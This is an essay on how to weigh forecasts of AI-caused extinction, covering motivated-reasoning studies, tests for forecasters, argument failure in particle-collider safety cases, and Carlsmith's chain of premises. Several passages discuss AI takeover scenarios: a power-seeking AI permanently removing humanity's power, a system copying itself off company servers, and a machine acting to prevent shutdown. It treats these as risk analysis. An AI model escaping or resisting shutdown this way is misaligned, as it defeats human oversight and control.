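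Many people have motives both to overestimate and to underestimate the risk of a catastrophe. An AI safety researcher may want his career to matter, which favors a high estimate, and also want his children to live, which favors a low one. A listener therefore can't tell from his motives whether his estimate is too high, too low, or correct.

### Whether clever people are more biased

Psychologists have tried to measure the effect of motive by giving people evidence that their political side would like or dislike. In the best-known experiment, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested the *numeracy* of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability and willingness to reason with numbers. They then showed each person the results of an invented study. Some saw a study of a skin cream, and others saw a study of cities that had banned people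 from carrying concealed handguns. One version of the handgun study looked like this, with the last column added:

| | Crime fell | Crime rose | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 75 | 223 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 21 | 107 | 84% |

The correct answer is that crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban. The ban looks harmful at first glance because of the largest number in the table, 223, but that number is large because far more cities had a ban. For other participants, the researchers swapped the column headings so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

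Most participants (59%) got the task wrong. When the table was about skin cream, numerate people did better and politics made no difference. When it was about guns, numeracy helped mainly those whose politics the correct answer suited. Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it suited their politics than if it didn't, compared with 25 points for the less numerate. They concluded that numerate people accept the first-glance answer when they like it and do the harder calculation when they don't.

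If this were true in general, it would be a reason to distrust experts who have a stake in a forecast, since the most skilled would be the best at fooling themselves. But the difference between the two groups was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could have been as small as 4.

Later attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted one independent success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. Kahan had suggested that the failures came from small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers confirmed was adequate. They kept the numbers from the original study and used five topics, including guns, health care and immigration.

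People were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. This gap was nearly the same at every level of numeracy, and more numerate people did better whether or not they liked the answer. On guns, the topic of the original experiment, the gap was if anything larger among less numerate people, at 19 points for those below the median and 2 points for those above it, though this difference could have been chance.

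One of the six failures was *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, in which Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) found the original pattern among 1,000 adults when they sorted people by their existing opinion about gun control, but not by political identity. They registered their plan only after analysing the first 429 responses, which makes the result less secure. People were also 75% more accurate, whatever their politics, when the same data appeared as shaded lines instead of a table, so confusion probably caused much of the error in these experiments.

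These results suggest that people are modestly biased towards their own side when they read evidence, and that skill neither reduces nor increases this bias. So a listener has no good reason to treat an AI researcher's technical ability as a sign of bias. A listener also can't convert a nine-point gap in how often people read a table correctly into percentage points of extinction risk.

### Motive or prior belief

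Even the nine-point gap may not be entirely due to motive. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticised the two standard designs in this research. In one, used by Kahan and colleagues, the same methods lead to a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, a friendly or a hostile party endorses the same information. Varying the conclusion or the endorsement affects both what people want to believe and how plausible the conclusion is given their existing beliefs, and a sensible person takes that plausibility into account.

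Suppose that a reader is 90% sure, for good reasons, that a policy works. She also thinks that 70% of studies are sound and get the right answer, while the other 30% are so bad that their answer is a coin toss. If a new study reports that the policy works, the chance that the study is sound is

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 81%

If it reports that the policy fails, the chance is

0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 32%

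A reader can be right to trust one study of a policy much more than another with identical methods if its result better fits what she already has good reason to believe. She may not care at all whether the policy works. Similarly, someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone will look harder for mistakes in an alarming experiment than in a reassuring one. An observer who notices this cannot tell whether it comes from what the person wants to be true or from what they already believe.

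Stagnaro and colleagues asked for people's opinions first, to try to separate the effect of prior beliefs from other causes of the political gap. Allowing for those beliefs reduced the gap only from 9.3 points to 8.1. This suggests that most of the gap was due to something other than belief about the particular policy, although a single question can't capture everything a person believes.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found a better way to separate motivated reasoning from sound updating. In the odds formula used earlier, each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, and multiplying the starting odds by two of these ratios gives the same result in either order. If the order changes what people end up believing, something other than sound updating is affecting their beliefs. The first study used real ballot proposals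 and 1,500 Americans. Some learned which party's politicians supported a proposal before they read a reason for or against it, and others learned it afterwards. People followed their own party's politicians, but the order made no difference, so there was no sign that party loyalty had distorted how they read the reason.

In their second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. The assignment was no evidence of whether the proposal was a good idea, but it affected how people said they would vote. Among people who learned their side only after reading the evidence, the group arguing in favour said they would vote yes about 7% more often than the group arguing the other side. The difference was almost 12% among people who knew their side before reading, apparently because they read the evidence with their argument in mind.

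This study is a working paper about ballot proposals, and its participants argued only once. It is still more directly relevant to forecasts of catastrophe than the experiments with tables, because the best-known forecasters on both sides argue in public for years. It suggests that listeners should find out whether a forecaster studied the evidence before or after joining a campaign or company. A forecaster who joined first has more bias to correct for, although nobody has measured how much.

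### Wishing and fearing

Wishful thinking is a more specific accusation, that people think an event is more likely because they want it to happen. In the classic experiment, people learn what share of a pack of cards is marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money. They predict a marked card more often when it would win them money. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, a 2007 review by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl, found that this effect was clear in the card experiments but weak and inconsistent when people had to give a probability. A plausible reason, which Windschitl and colleagues later tested, is that people who have to guess yes or no about a toss-up may as well guess the outcome they want. If so, asking for a probability removes some of the wishful thinking.

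Few people who fear extinction want it, so wishful thinking would lower their estimates. But they might still overestimate its probability because it would be so terrible. Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn tested this in *Estimating the probability of negative events* (2009). They displayed the chance of an event visually, so that everybody could see the correct answer, and varied only how bad the event would be. People judged a controllable event to be more likely when its consequences were extremely bad than when they were roughly neutral.

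Harris, Corner and Hahn suggested that people shade their answers because one kind of error does more harm than the other. They did not conclude that fear distorts belief. An engineer who underestimates the chance that a dam will burst may cause many deaths, while one who overestimates it wastes some concrete.

Suppose an engineer thinks the true risk could be anything between 0% and 10%, all equally likely. Her middle estimate is 5%. If underestimating the risk by one percentage point does nine times as much harm as overestimating it by one point, she minimises the expected harm by reporting 9%, because that figure has a 90% chance of being at least as high as the true risk. She has added a safety margin, and she could say so if anyone asked.

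This experiment is the most relevant to forecasts of catastrophe, because extinction by AI would be extremely bad and many forecasters think people can prevent it. But it doesn't justify cutting any forecaster's estimate by a fixed amount, because the participants were judging imaginary events and the experiment didn't show how large the effect would be for specialists or for probabilities of one in a thousand. It is a reason to ask Evan Hubinger whether his 10% is a middle estimate or includes a safety margin. If it includes a margin, a government that multiplies the 10% by the number of lives at stake will count the severity of extinction twice.

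### The lifetime test

Another suspicion is that people predict transformative technology for dates when they will still be alive to enjoy it. In the 1990s the computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that colleagues who expected people to upload their minds into computers tended to expect it around the time they themselves would turn seventy. The writer Kevin Kelly later named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after her and the journalist Joel Garreau.

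Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012). They collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s, and compared the dates with how long each forecaster could expect to live. The predictions did not cluster around the ends of the forecasters' lives. Instead, more than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years from when they made their prediction. A date in that range is close enough to interest people, but nobody will soon hold the forecaster to it.

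The lifetime test has lost most of its use since then. Forecasts of disaster within ten years fall inside the expected lifetime of almost everyone who makes them, so the test can't distinguish between these forecasters. The predictions Armstrong and Sotala tested were also about when AI would arrive, which many of the people making them hoped for. A pattern in those predictions would not show that people choose convenient dates for their own extinction.

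### Suspicion about every judgement

Some critics suspect that the bias comes from evolution rather than from money or status. Jim Buhler makes an argument of this kind in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, which is about whether preventing extinction is good in the very long run, not how likely extinction is. *Longtermism* is roughly the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter enormously, and Buhler calls it optimistic when its supporters think saving humanity makes that future better.

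Whether saving humanity would improve the distant future depends on many things nobody can measure, such as how our descendants will treat other beings. Buhler thinks two experts could know every argument and still disagree, because each has to weigh the arguments by intuition. He calls these intuitions judgement calls and asks where they come from. Perhaps evolution favoured people who liked the idea of more descendants, whether or not more descendants would improve the distant future. If so, the intuition that humanity should survive would be unreliable. Buhler says this would show only that people may have no grounds for an opinion either way, not that extinction is good.

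He also answers the charge that he commits the genetic fallacy. He replies that the origin of a belief hardly matters while there are arguments to examine, but when only an intuition is left, its origin may be all that anyone can assess.

One reader replied that it is easy to invent such a story for any view. The reader suggested that evolution might have favoured pessimism about the distant future because pessimism makes people concentrate on their own families, or indifference because thinking about it is tiring. The reader also pointed out that many people feel no need to create more happy lives, which would be odd if evolution had given everyone a strong bias towards a larger population. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that nobody can avoid judgement calls, and that anyone who rejects all beliefs that depend on them must also give up the belief that the external world exists.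 Buhler answered that he was only asking whether these particular judgement calls are reliable.

Hubinger's 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38% both depend partly on judgement calls. A critic of the higher figure could say that evolution made people too fearful, because fleeing from a false alarm does little harm. A defender could say that it made them too hopeful, because hopeful people take risks and have children. Without evidence that one of these biases is stronger, these arguments give no reason to prefer either figure.

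### Five tests for a forecaster

None of the experiments can show whether a particular person is reasoning from a wish, but a listener can look for behaviour that would be more common in sound judgement than in motivated reasoning.

| Test | What sound judgement predicts | What motive predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scrutiny | Looks for the same faults in welcome and unwelcome evidence | Accepts welcome evidence quickly and searches the rest until a fault turns up |
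| A stated observation | Says in advance what would change the forecast, and by how much | Names nothing, or explains the observation away when it comes |
| Cost | Keeps the view when it costs money, friends or a job | Softens the view as the cost rises |
| The opposing case | States it in a form that opponents accept | States a version that is easy to refute |
| Movement | Sometimes revises the forecast against his own interest | Revises it only when that is convenient |

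Equal scrutiny is the hardest test to apply, because people with different prior beliefs rightly scrutinise the same evidence differently. It works best for faults that would weaken a study whatever it concluded. A critic who rejects the AI Impacts survey because only 15% of researchers replied should also reject a reassuring survey with the same response rate.

Stated observations allow a check by arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and says that she would raise it to 20% if an AI system copied itself out of a company's servers within a year. She thinks there is a 30% chance of this happening. As with the asteroid, her present figure has to equal the average of her possible future ones, so

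0.10 = 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × *x*

and *x* is about 5.7%. If the year passes without an escape, she should lower her estimate to 5.7%. A forecaster who would raise it after an escape and leave it unchanged otherwise is counting only the evidence she likes. The same goes for a sceptic who becomes more confident after every quiet year but would call an escape a mere software fault.

Giving up money for a belief mostly shows sincerity, as it did when Jacob Coxon gave up his shares. A person who gives up a salary may also gain admiration from people whose opinion he values more than the money.

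Asking forecasters to state the opposing case tests their knowledge as well as their fairness, so a well-read partisan can pass. The exercise may still help them, because arguing for one side seems to shift people towards it. Someone who has spent years arguing for one side could try preparing the other side's case before looking at new evidence.

A change of view that goes against the speaker's interest is probably the most informative of the five, provided the listener identifies that interest beforehand. Otherwise the listener can always find some interest that the change served, such as the great deal of attention that converts from optimism to alarm, or the reverse, often get.

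Nobody seems to have checked these tests against forecasters whose motives were known, so there are no likelihood ratios for the tests. A reader can reasonably let each test shift their opinion of a forecaster slightly.

### Hinton and Schmidt

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that helped to create modern AI, is a useful example from the alarmed side because his views changed in public. When he resigned from Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. As Ball recounts, he resigned so that he could talk more freely about AI's dangers, and on 9 September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

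It counts in Geoffrey Hinton's favor that he changed his view in response to what AI systems had begun to do, and that his new view reflects badly on his life's work. Andreessen's theory that alarmed inventors are claiming credit would count this against him, but that theory fits any inventor who expresses regret, sincere or not. Hinton's departure from Google is weak evidence of his motives, since he was 75 and didn't need the job. He also calls a figure "not unreasonable" without saying what observation would lower it. An interviewer could ask him whether several years of well-behaved AI agents would do so, and by how much.

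As an example of a reassuring view, Swoboda and colleagues quote Eric Schmidt, who was executive chairman of Google's parent company in 2016. Asked about the idea that AI could cause human extinction, he replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He thought people would then turn the computers off.

Schmidt's answer was convenient for him, since his company was investing heavily in AI. It also did not address the opposing argument that a capable machine with almost any goal would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. But he does better than Hinton at stating an observation that would count against his view, at least by implication. He would lose his reason for confidence if people failed to notice a dangerous system, or noticed it and could not turn it off.

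By 2023 Schmidt was warning that AI posed an existential risk, but he had already left the company, so this change of view may not have gone against his interest. Swoboda and colleagues add that he worried more about malicious people using AI than about a superintelligence, so he may still believe what he said about turning the computers off.

On this evidence, profit poorly explains Hinton's alarm but could explain Schmidt's earlier confidence. A listener who knew nothing else might trust Hinton's judgement slightly more. The listener's estimate of the probability of extinction should change much less, because whether people can switch off a superintelligence depends on the machine and their precautions, not on Schmidt's business interests in 2016.

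### When the motive is real

Like any other debunking argument, proof that a speaker has a motive is a reason to disregard their word, but the rest of the evidence still has to be examined. A defence lawyer would call her client innocent whether or not he was, but an alibi she presents may be genuine.

A motive can also affect which evidence the listener sees. Suppose a test makes a dangerous AI system look dangerous half the time and a harmless one look dangerous 5% of the time. If a researcher plans a single test and reports an alarming result, the likelihood ratio is 10, and a listener who thought the system had a 5% chance of being dangerous should raise that to about 34%. Now suppose the researcher runs 20 such tests and reports only that at least one was alarming. At least one alarming result is almost certain if the system is dangerous, but it will also occur 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰)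 if the system is harmless. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6, and the listener should go from 5% to only about 8%.

A company that wants to reassure its customers can do the same thing by publishing only the tests its system passed. In both cases people need to know how many tests there were and how they all came out. An honest researcher who ran 20 tests and mentioned only the alarming one, because the others seemed dull, would mislead people just as much.

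## Checking the argument behind the number

Suppose engineers calculate from the strength of the concrete and the pressure of the water that a new dam has a one in a billion chance of bursting. They are honest and gain nothing from a low figure. But the chance that one of them confused feet with metres is far higher than one in a billion. Their figure is the risk of a burst if they made no serious mistake, and the people living below the dam need a figure that also accounts for the chance that they did.

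*Argument failure* is the possibility that the reasoning or model behind a probability is itself wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how to account for this possibility in *Probing the Improbable*, using the safety of particle colliders as their test case.

### The rule for argument failure

Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument is sound. The rule has the same form as the formula for turning a conditional forecast into an overall one:

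P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The engineers' figure is P(X | A), the risk of disaster if their argument is sound. Someone judging the forecast also needs the chance that the argument is flawed, P(not A), and the risk of disaster in that case, P(X | not A).

For illustration, Ord and colleagues set both the chance that a report is seriously flawed and the chance of disaster if it is at one in a thousand. Among a million reports that each claim a risk of one in a billion, a thousand would then contain a serious flaw, and one of that thousand would end in disaster. The other 999,000 would together account for about a thousandth of a disaster. The risk per report is therefore just over one in a million, a thousand times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the flawed reports, so refining a calculation until it gave one in a trillion would achieve almost nothing,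 and it would be better to ask someone else to check it.

The same applies when scientists call a disaster impossible. They mean it is impossible if their present beliefs are correct. That makes P(X | A) zero, but the risk is still one in a million.

A flaw in the argument could mean that the true risk is either higher or lower than claimed, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. But when the claimed risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be far higher, so doubt about the argument almost always raises the estimate. For the same reason, doubt lowers an estimate that disaster is nearly certain.

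### How often arguments fail

To estimate the failure rate, Ord and colleagues started with retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database had been retracted. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum for the rate of serious flaws, because journals retract a paper only when someone notices the flaw and it matters.

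They also divide an argument into three parts, each of which can fail separately.

| Part | What it covers | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The general laws that the argument relies on | Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it |
| Model | How the scientists apply those laws to the case | In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7, and it exploded with 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 |
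| Calculation | The arithmetic and the software | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because a contractor's program used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones |

The argument is sound only if all three are good enough. If each has a 99.9% chance of being good enough, the argument fails about 3 times in 1,000. There are some data on calculation errors. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1% to 2% of the time, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results, largely from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues think it is reasonable to guess that people who assess risks make one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

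These rates are only loosely relevant to any particular safety case. A rounding error seldom reverses a conclusion, and physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, as Ord and colleagues accept. But the weakest point in the method is P(X | not A), for which they have no data. A flaw in an argument for safety does not create a danger, so a judge who finds a flaw goes back to what he would have believed without the argument.

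Critics also worried that the rule would forbid everything, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster. The rule is useful only if someone has described how the disaster could happen.

They also apply the rule to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value. A reported risk of one in a billion then becomes 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. Even a reader who thinks they are probably wrong should therefore multiply the reported risk in this example by about a hundred.

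### The collider safety case

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000, some people feared it would destroy the Earth. Their main worry was *strange matter*, a hypothetical form of matter that might be more stable than ordinary matter. If the collider made a small, negatively charged lump of it, called a *strangelet*, the lump would attract atomic nuclei and convert them into more strange matter, growing until it had consumed the planet.

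Physicists replied that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years with energies as high as the collider's without destroying it. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz made a related argument from exploding stars and calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the 2 in a billion limit.

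In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument ignored the fact that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The episode shows that experts can overlook a flaw in a report on which a great deal depends. But the corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, which suggests that this flaw had not concealed any danger.

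Critics of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was about to start near Geneva, feared that it would create black holes that could destroy the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered them in 2008 with three arguments. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped charged black holes made by cosmic rays and survived them. If they were both stable and neutral, they either would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this method because each argument covers some of the cases in which the one before it fails.

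Combining several arguments works best when they don't share assumptions. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. If they all depend on the same theory, a flaw in that theory may undermine them all at once. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), later work in string theory undermined the theoretical grounds on which the physicist Frank Wilczek had ruled out black holes at the colliders of his day.

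Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned one below 10⁻⁴⁰ while speaking in Oxford. That figure may fairly describe what the theories imply. The total risk can be that low only if the chance that the theories are wrong in a dangerous way is also below 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody has ever had good grounds for that much confidence in a theory.

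Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk of disaster would have to be if the safety argument were flawed. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment (the probability of disaster multiplied by the 6.5 billion people then alive), that probability would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, which they considered generous, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument. They concluded that the safety report should not be the final word, but they did not conclude that the collider was dangerous.

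Multiplying guesses can't settle whether a limit of 0.15% is too bold. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, black holes would have to form, fail to evaporate, lose their charge and grow quickly. Giving each of these a 10% chance yields 0.01%, well under the limit, but that assumes the four are independent. If the safety argument has failed, it may have failed because one of them is true, which could make the others more likely. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but as with forecasts of extinction by AI, survival is hardly any evidence either way.

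### Kent's criticism of the collider bounds

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent played devil's advocate and looked for hidden assumptions in the earlier RHIC case. He found an important one in the argument from the Moon, which a review group led by Wit Busza had used. RHIC was going to collide gold with gold, but cosmic rays and the lunar surface contain very little gold or anything as heavy, so the reviewers also considered collisions involving iron. The largest risk consistent with the Moon's survival depended on which collisions and what energy they considered relevant.

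| Collisions that resemble those at RHIC | Largest risk over ten years, at a lower energy | Largest risk over ten years, at RHIC's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Iron with iron | 2 in 100 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei with iron | 2 in a million | No limit |
| Very heavy nuclei with each other | No limit | No limit |

The reviewers thought the lower energy slightly more likely to produce strangelets. They admitted in their analysis that the closest match to RHIC gave no limit, but left this out of their summary. Kent also found a gap in the argument from exploding stars. A strangelet with a lifetime between a millionth of a second and a million years might survive long enough to destroy the Earth, but almost none produced in space would survive long enough to reach a forming star. The absence of extra explosions would then not be evidence against such strangelets.

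Kent did not think a strangelet disaster was likely, but he argued that ordinary scientific habits are unsuitable for judging such a risk. A physicist who ignores an idea with a 1% chance of being right is usually making good use of her time. But a 1% chance of error, or even one in a million, is alarmingly high when the error could kill everyone.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined the *bounds* that physicists had calculated. These were the largest risks that the evidence allowed, and the true risk could have been zero. Kent argued that a bound is reassuring by itself only if people would go ahead with the experiment knowing that the risk was that high. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz's main bound was 2 in 100 million over ten years. Multiplied by 6 billion people, that is 120 expected deaths, and Busza's most cautious bound gives 60,000. Kent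 was sure that no government would authorise an experiment certain to kill 120 people, though it is disputed whether a tiny chance of a vast loss should be treated as equivalent to a certain loss of the expected number of lives.

Some of the physicists' statements did not follow from their own figures. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their bound allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. The first version of Busza's review described a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

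In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed how the reviewers had come to write this. If disaster at RHIC had been almost certain, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon during its lifetime. The Moon's chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so its survival looks very reassuring. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC was 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon is one, and its chance of surviving is e⁻¹, or about 37%. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but is hardly any evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

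Busza's group withdrew its reassuring descriptions after Kent criticised them, and relied instead on the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets, which Kent did not dispute. Kent was more troubled that the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the original review. As far as he knew, Brookhaven had never sought new authorisation, and in April 2003 its website still linked to the uncorrected version.

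In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), Kent recalls that colleagues resisted the elementary point that a risk depends on the size of the loss as well as its probability. He thinks their arguments would meet much more formidable resistance today. In the same passage he gives the bound as 2 in 100,000. This looks like the figure he had corrected to 1 in 100,000 in 2015, after Eric Johnson queried it. The slip doesn't affect his argument, but it shows how an error can persist after it has been corrected, even in the work of someone who looks for such errors.

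Kent recommends much the same remedy as Ord and colleagues, in which one team makes the case for safety, another tries to refute it, and the two keep exchanging criticisms. Ord and colleagues add that other people should repeat the calculations, and that if a method also predicts smaller, more common disasters, scientists should test it on those. AI companies could already use two teams and have other people repeat their calculations, but they have no agreed method to test on smaller disasters.

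### Using the rule on an alarming forecast

Most forecasts about AI are far above one in a billion, so the rule often lowers them. Suppose that a writer argues for a 30% chance of extinction. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 0.1% if it isn't. The result is

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 6.1%

The reader is 80% confident that the argument is wrong but is still left with a risk of about 6%. Someone who says "I don't find the argument convincing" and then acts as if the risk were zero has skipped this calculation.

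The 0.1% needs its own support, just as P(X | not A) did for the colliders. A reader who thinks AI could kill everyone in several other ways might put the risk at 5% even if this argument fails, which would make the total 10%. The same adjustment also changes low forecasts. Someone who is 90% confident in the reasoning behind the superforecasters' 0.38%, and would put the risk at 5% if that reasoning were wrong, gets a total of about 0.84%, more than twice the original figure.

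Listeners can easily apply this discount twice. The rule converts a risk that assumes the argument is sound into an overall risk, but many forecasters state an overall risk to begin with. When Evan Hubinger says "more than 10%", he may already have allowed for the chance that his reasoning is wrong. If so, a listener who multiplies his figure by the chance that he is right counts the same doubt again. The listener can still disagree with him, but should ask what the figure includes before adjusting it.

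### Chains of assumptions

Steven Pinker has long suspected that forecasts of AI disaster depend on too many assumptions. He wrote in 2023 that such reasoning "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals". The economist Tyler Cowen, who quoted the passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, said his own view was not far from Pinker's.

The arithmetic supports Pinker's suspicion. If a disaster requires several things to happen, its probability is the product

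P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each *p* is the probability of one step, given that all the earlier steps have happened. Six steps that are each 80% likely give 0.8⁶, or 26%. Six steps at 50% give 1.6%, the chance of tossing six heads in a row. A story can therefore seem believable at every point and still be improbable as a whole.

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* quotes Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson on the conditions that would make strangelets dangerous. Strangelets would have to exist, form reasonably stable lumps, be negatively charged and be small enough for RHIC to produce. Glashow and Wilson called the first condition conceivable and the others unlikely in various degrees. Kent notes that they also wrote that repeating the word "unlikely" was not enough to remove fear of a total disaster, which is why physicists looked for evidence from cosmic rays.

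The best-known chain of this kind for AI comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, who considered whether AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His argument has six premises, and he judged each one on the assumption that those before it are true:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and that make plans and understand what power would do for them.
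2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building systems that do, but that people still find attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, for instance more than $1 trillion worth.
5. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
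6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities and got about 5%, which he called subjective and highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. If all six steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 61% to give 5%, and about 68% to give 10%. A forecaster can therefore double the result by becoming slightly more confident about each step. This is a reason to give little weight to the difference between 5% and 10%, though one figure may still be better than the other.

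Splitting the forecast into premises is still useful because it lets critics identify which ones they dispute. An engineer who thinks safe systems will be easy to build can dispute the third premise and accept the others. But multiplying the probabilities can also mislead, and defenders of high estimates have three replies to Pinker's complaint.

The steps in an argument may depend on each other. Suppose somebody thinks each of six steps is 50% likely when she considers it alone. If the first is true, she may have learnt that machines are harder to control than she thought, and the rest may become much more likely. With 50% for the first step and 90% for each of the other five, the total is about 30%, nearly twenty times the 1.6% she would get by multiplying six probabilities of 50%. Carlsmith's wording guards against this mistake, since he asks for each probability given the earlier premises.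 But it is hard to fully imagine a world in which four surprising things have already happened, and people who don't manage it will give probabilities that are too low.

Kent makes the same point about strangelets. He writes that if negatively charged strangelets could exist and RHIC could make them, the remaining steps to disaster would also be plausible.

Another reply is that several routes may lead to the same disaster. Four independent routes with a 1.6% chance each give a total of about 6%. Carlsmith says that his argument covers only one version of the worry, and it leaves out a terrorist who uses an obedient AI system to make a virus. If his 5% is right for the route he describes, the risk from AI as a whole must be at least that high. But adding up routes can overstate the risk if they share a step. If nobody ever builds a system capable enough for the first premise, many of the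 routes are ruled out at once.

The last reply is that anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Most people hesitate to assign a step 98% or 99%. If they assign 80% to each step, the total is 26% with six steps and 7% with twelve, even if the added steps are nearly certain and only restate parts of the original six. Carlsmith knew of this problem and added an appendix on the pitfalls of arguments with many steps.

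A good way to detect this is to apply the same method to the opposite conclusion. Suppose the plan for keeping people safe is that a company notices the danger, believes its own tests, delays its product, finds a solution, persuades its rivals to adopt it and keeps it working as the systems improve. If each of these six steps has an 80% chance of success, the plan again has a 26% chance of working and a 74% chance of failing. A reader who finds that figure absurd will object that there are other ways to stay safe and that success at one step makes success at the others more likely. Both objections are reasonable, and someone defending a forecast of disaster can make them too.

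### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, saying that debates are a poor way to find the truth, and published his objections in an open letter on 26 September. Alexander replied with his own letter, and Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). The exchange contains insults, but also a serious dispute about premises like Carlsmith's.

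Pinker's leading objection, as Alexander quotes it, is that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity, on a scale that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to a superintelligence that knows everything. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. If so, calling a future system "more intelligent than people" would reveal little about what it could do, just as being the world's best chess player doesn't qualify anyone to run an army.

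Alexander replies that his argument doesn't need such a strong claim. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later systems will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He cites a 2017 joke paper that claimed to prove machines could never be larger than humans, because size has many dimensions. Alexander thinks words such as "bigger" and "smarter" are vague only in close cases. A snake is longer than a person but not as tall, so it is unclear which is bigger, but a cruise ship is bigger than a person by any sensible measure.

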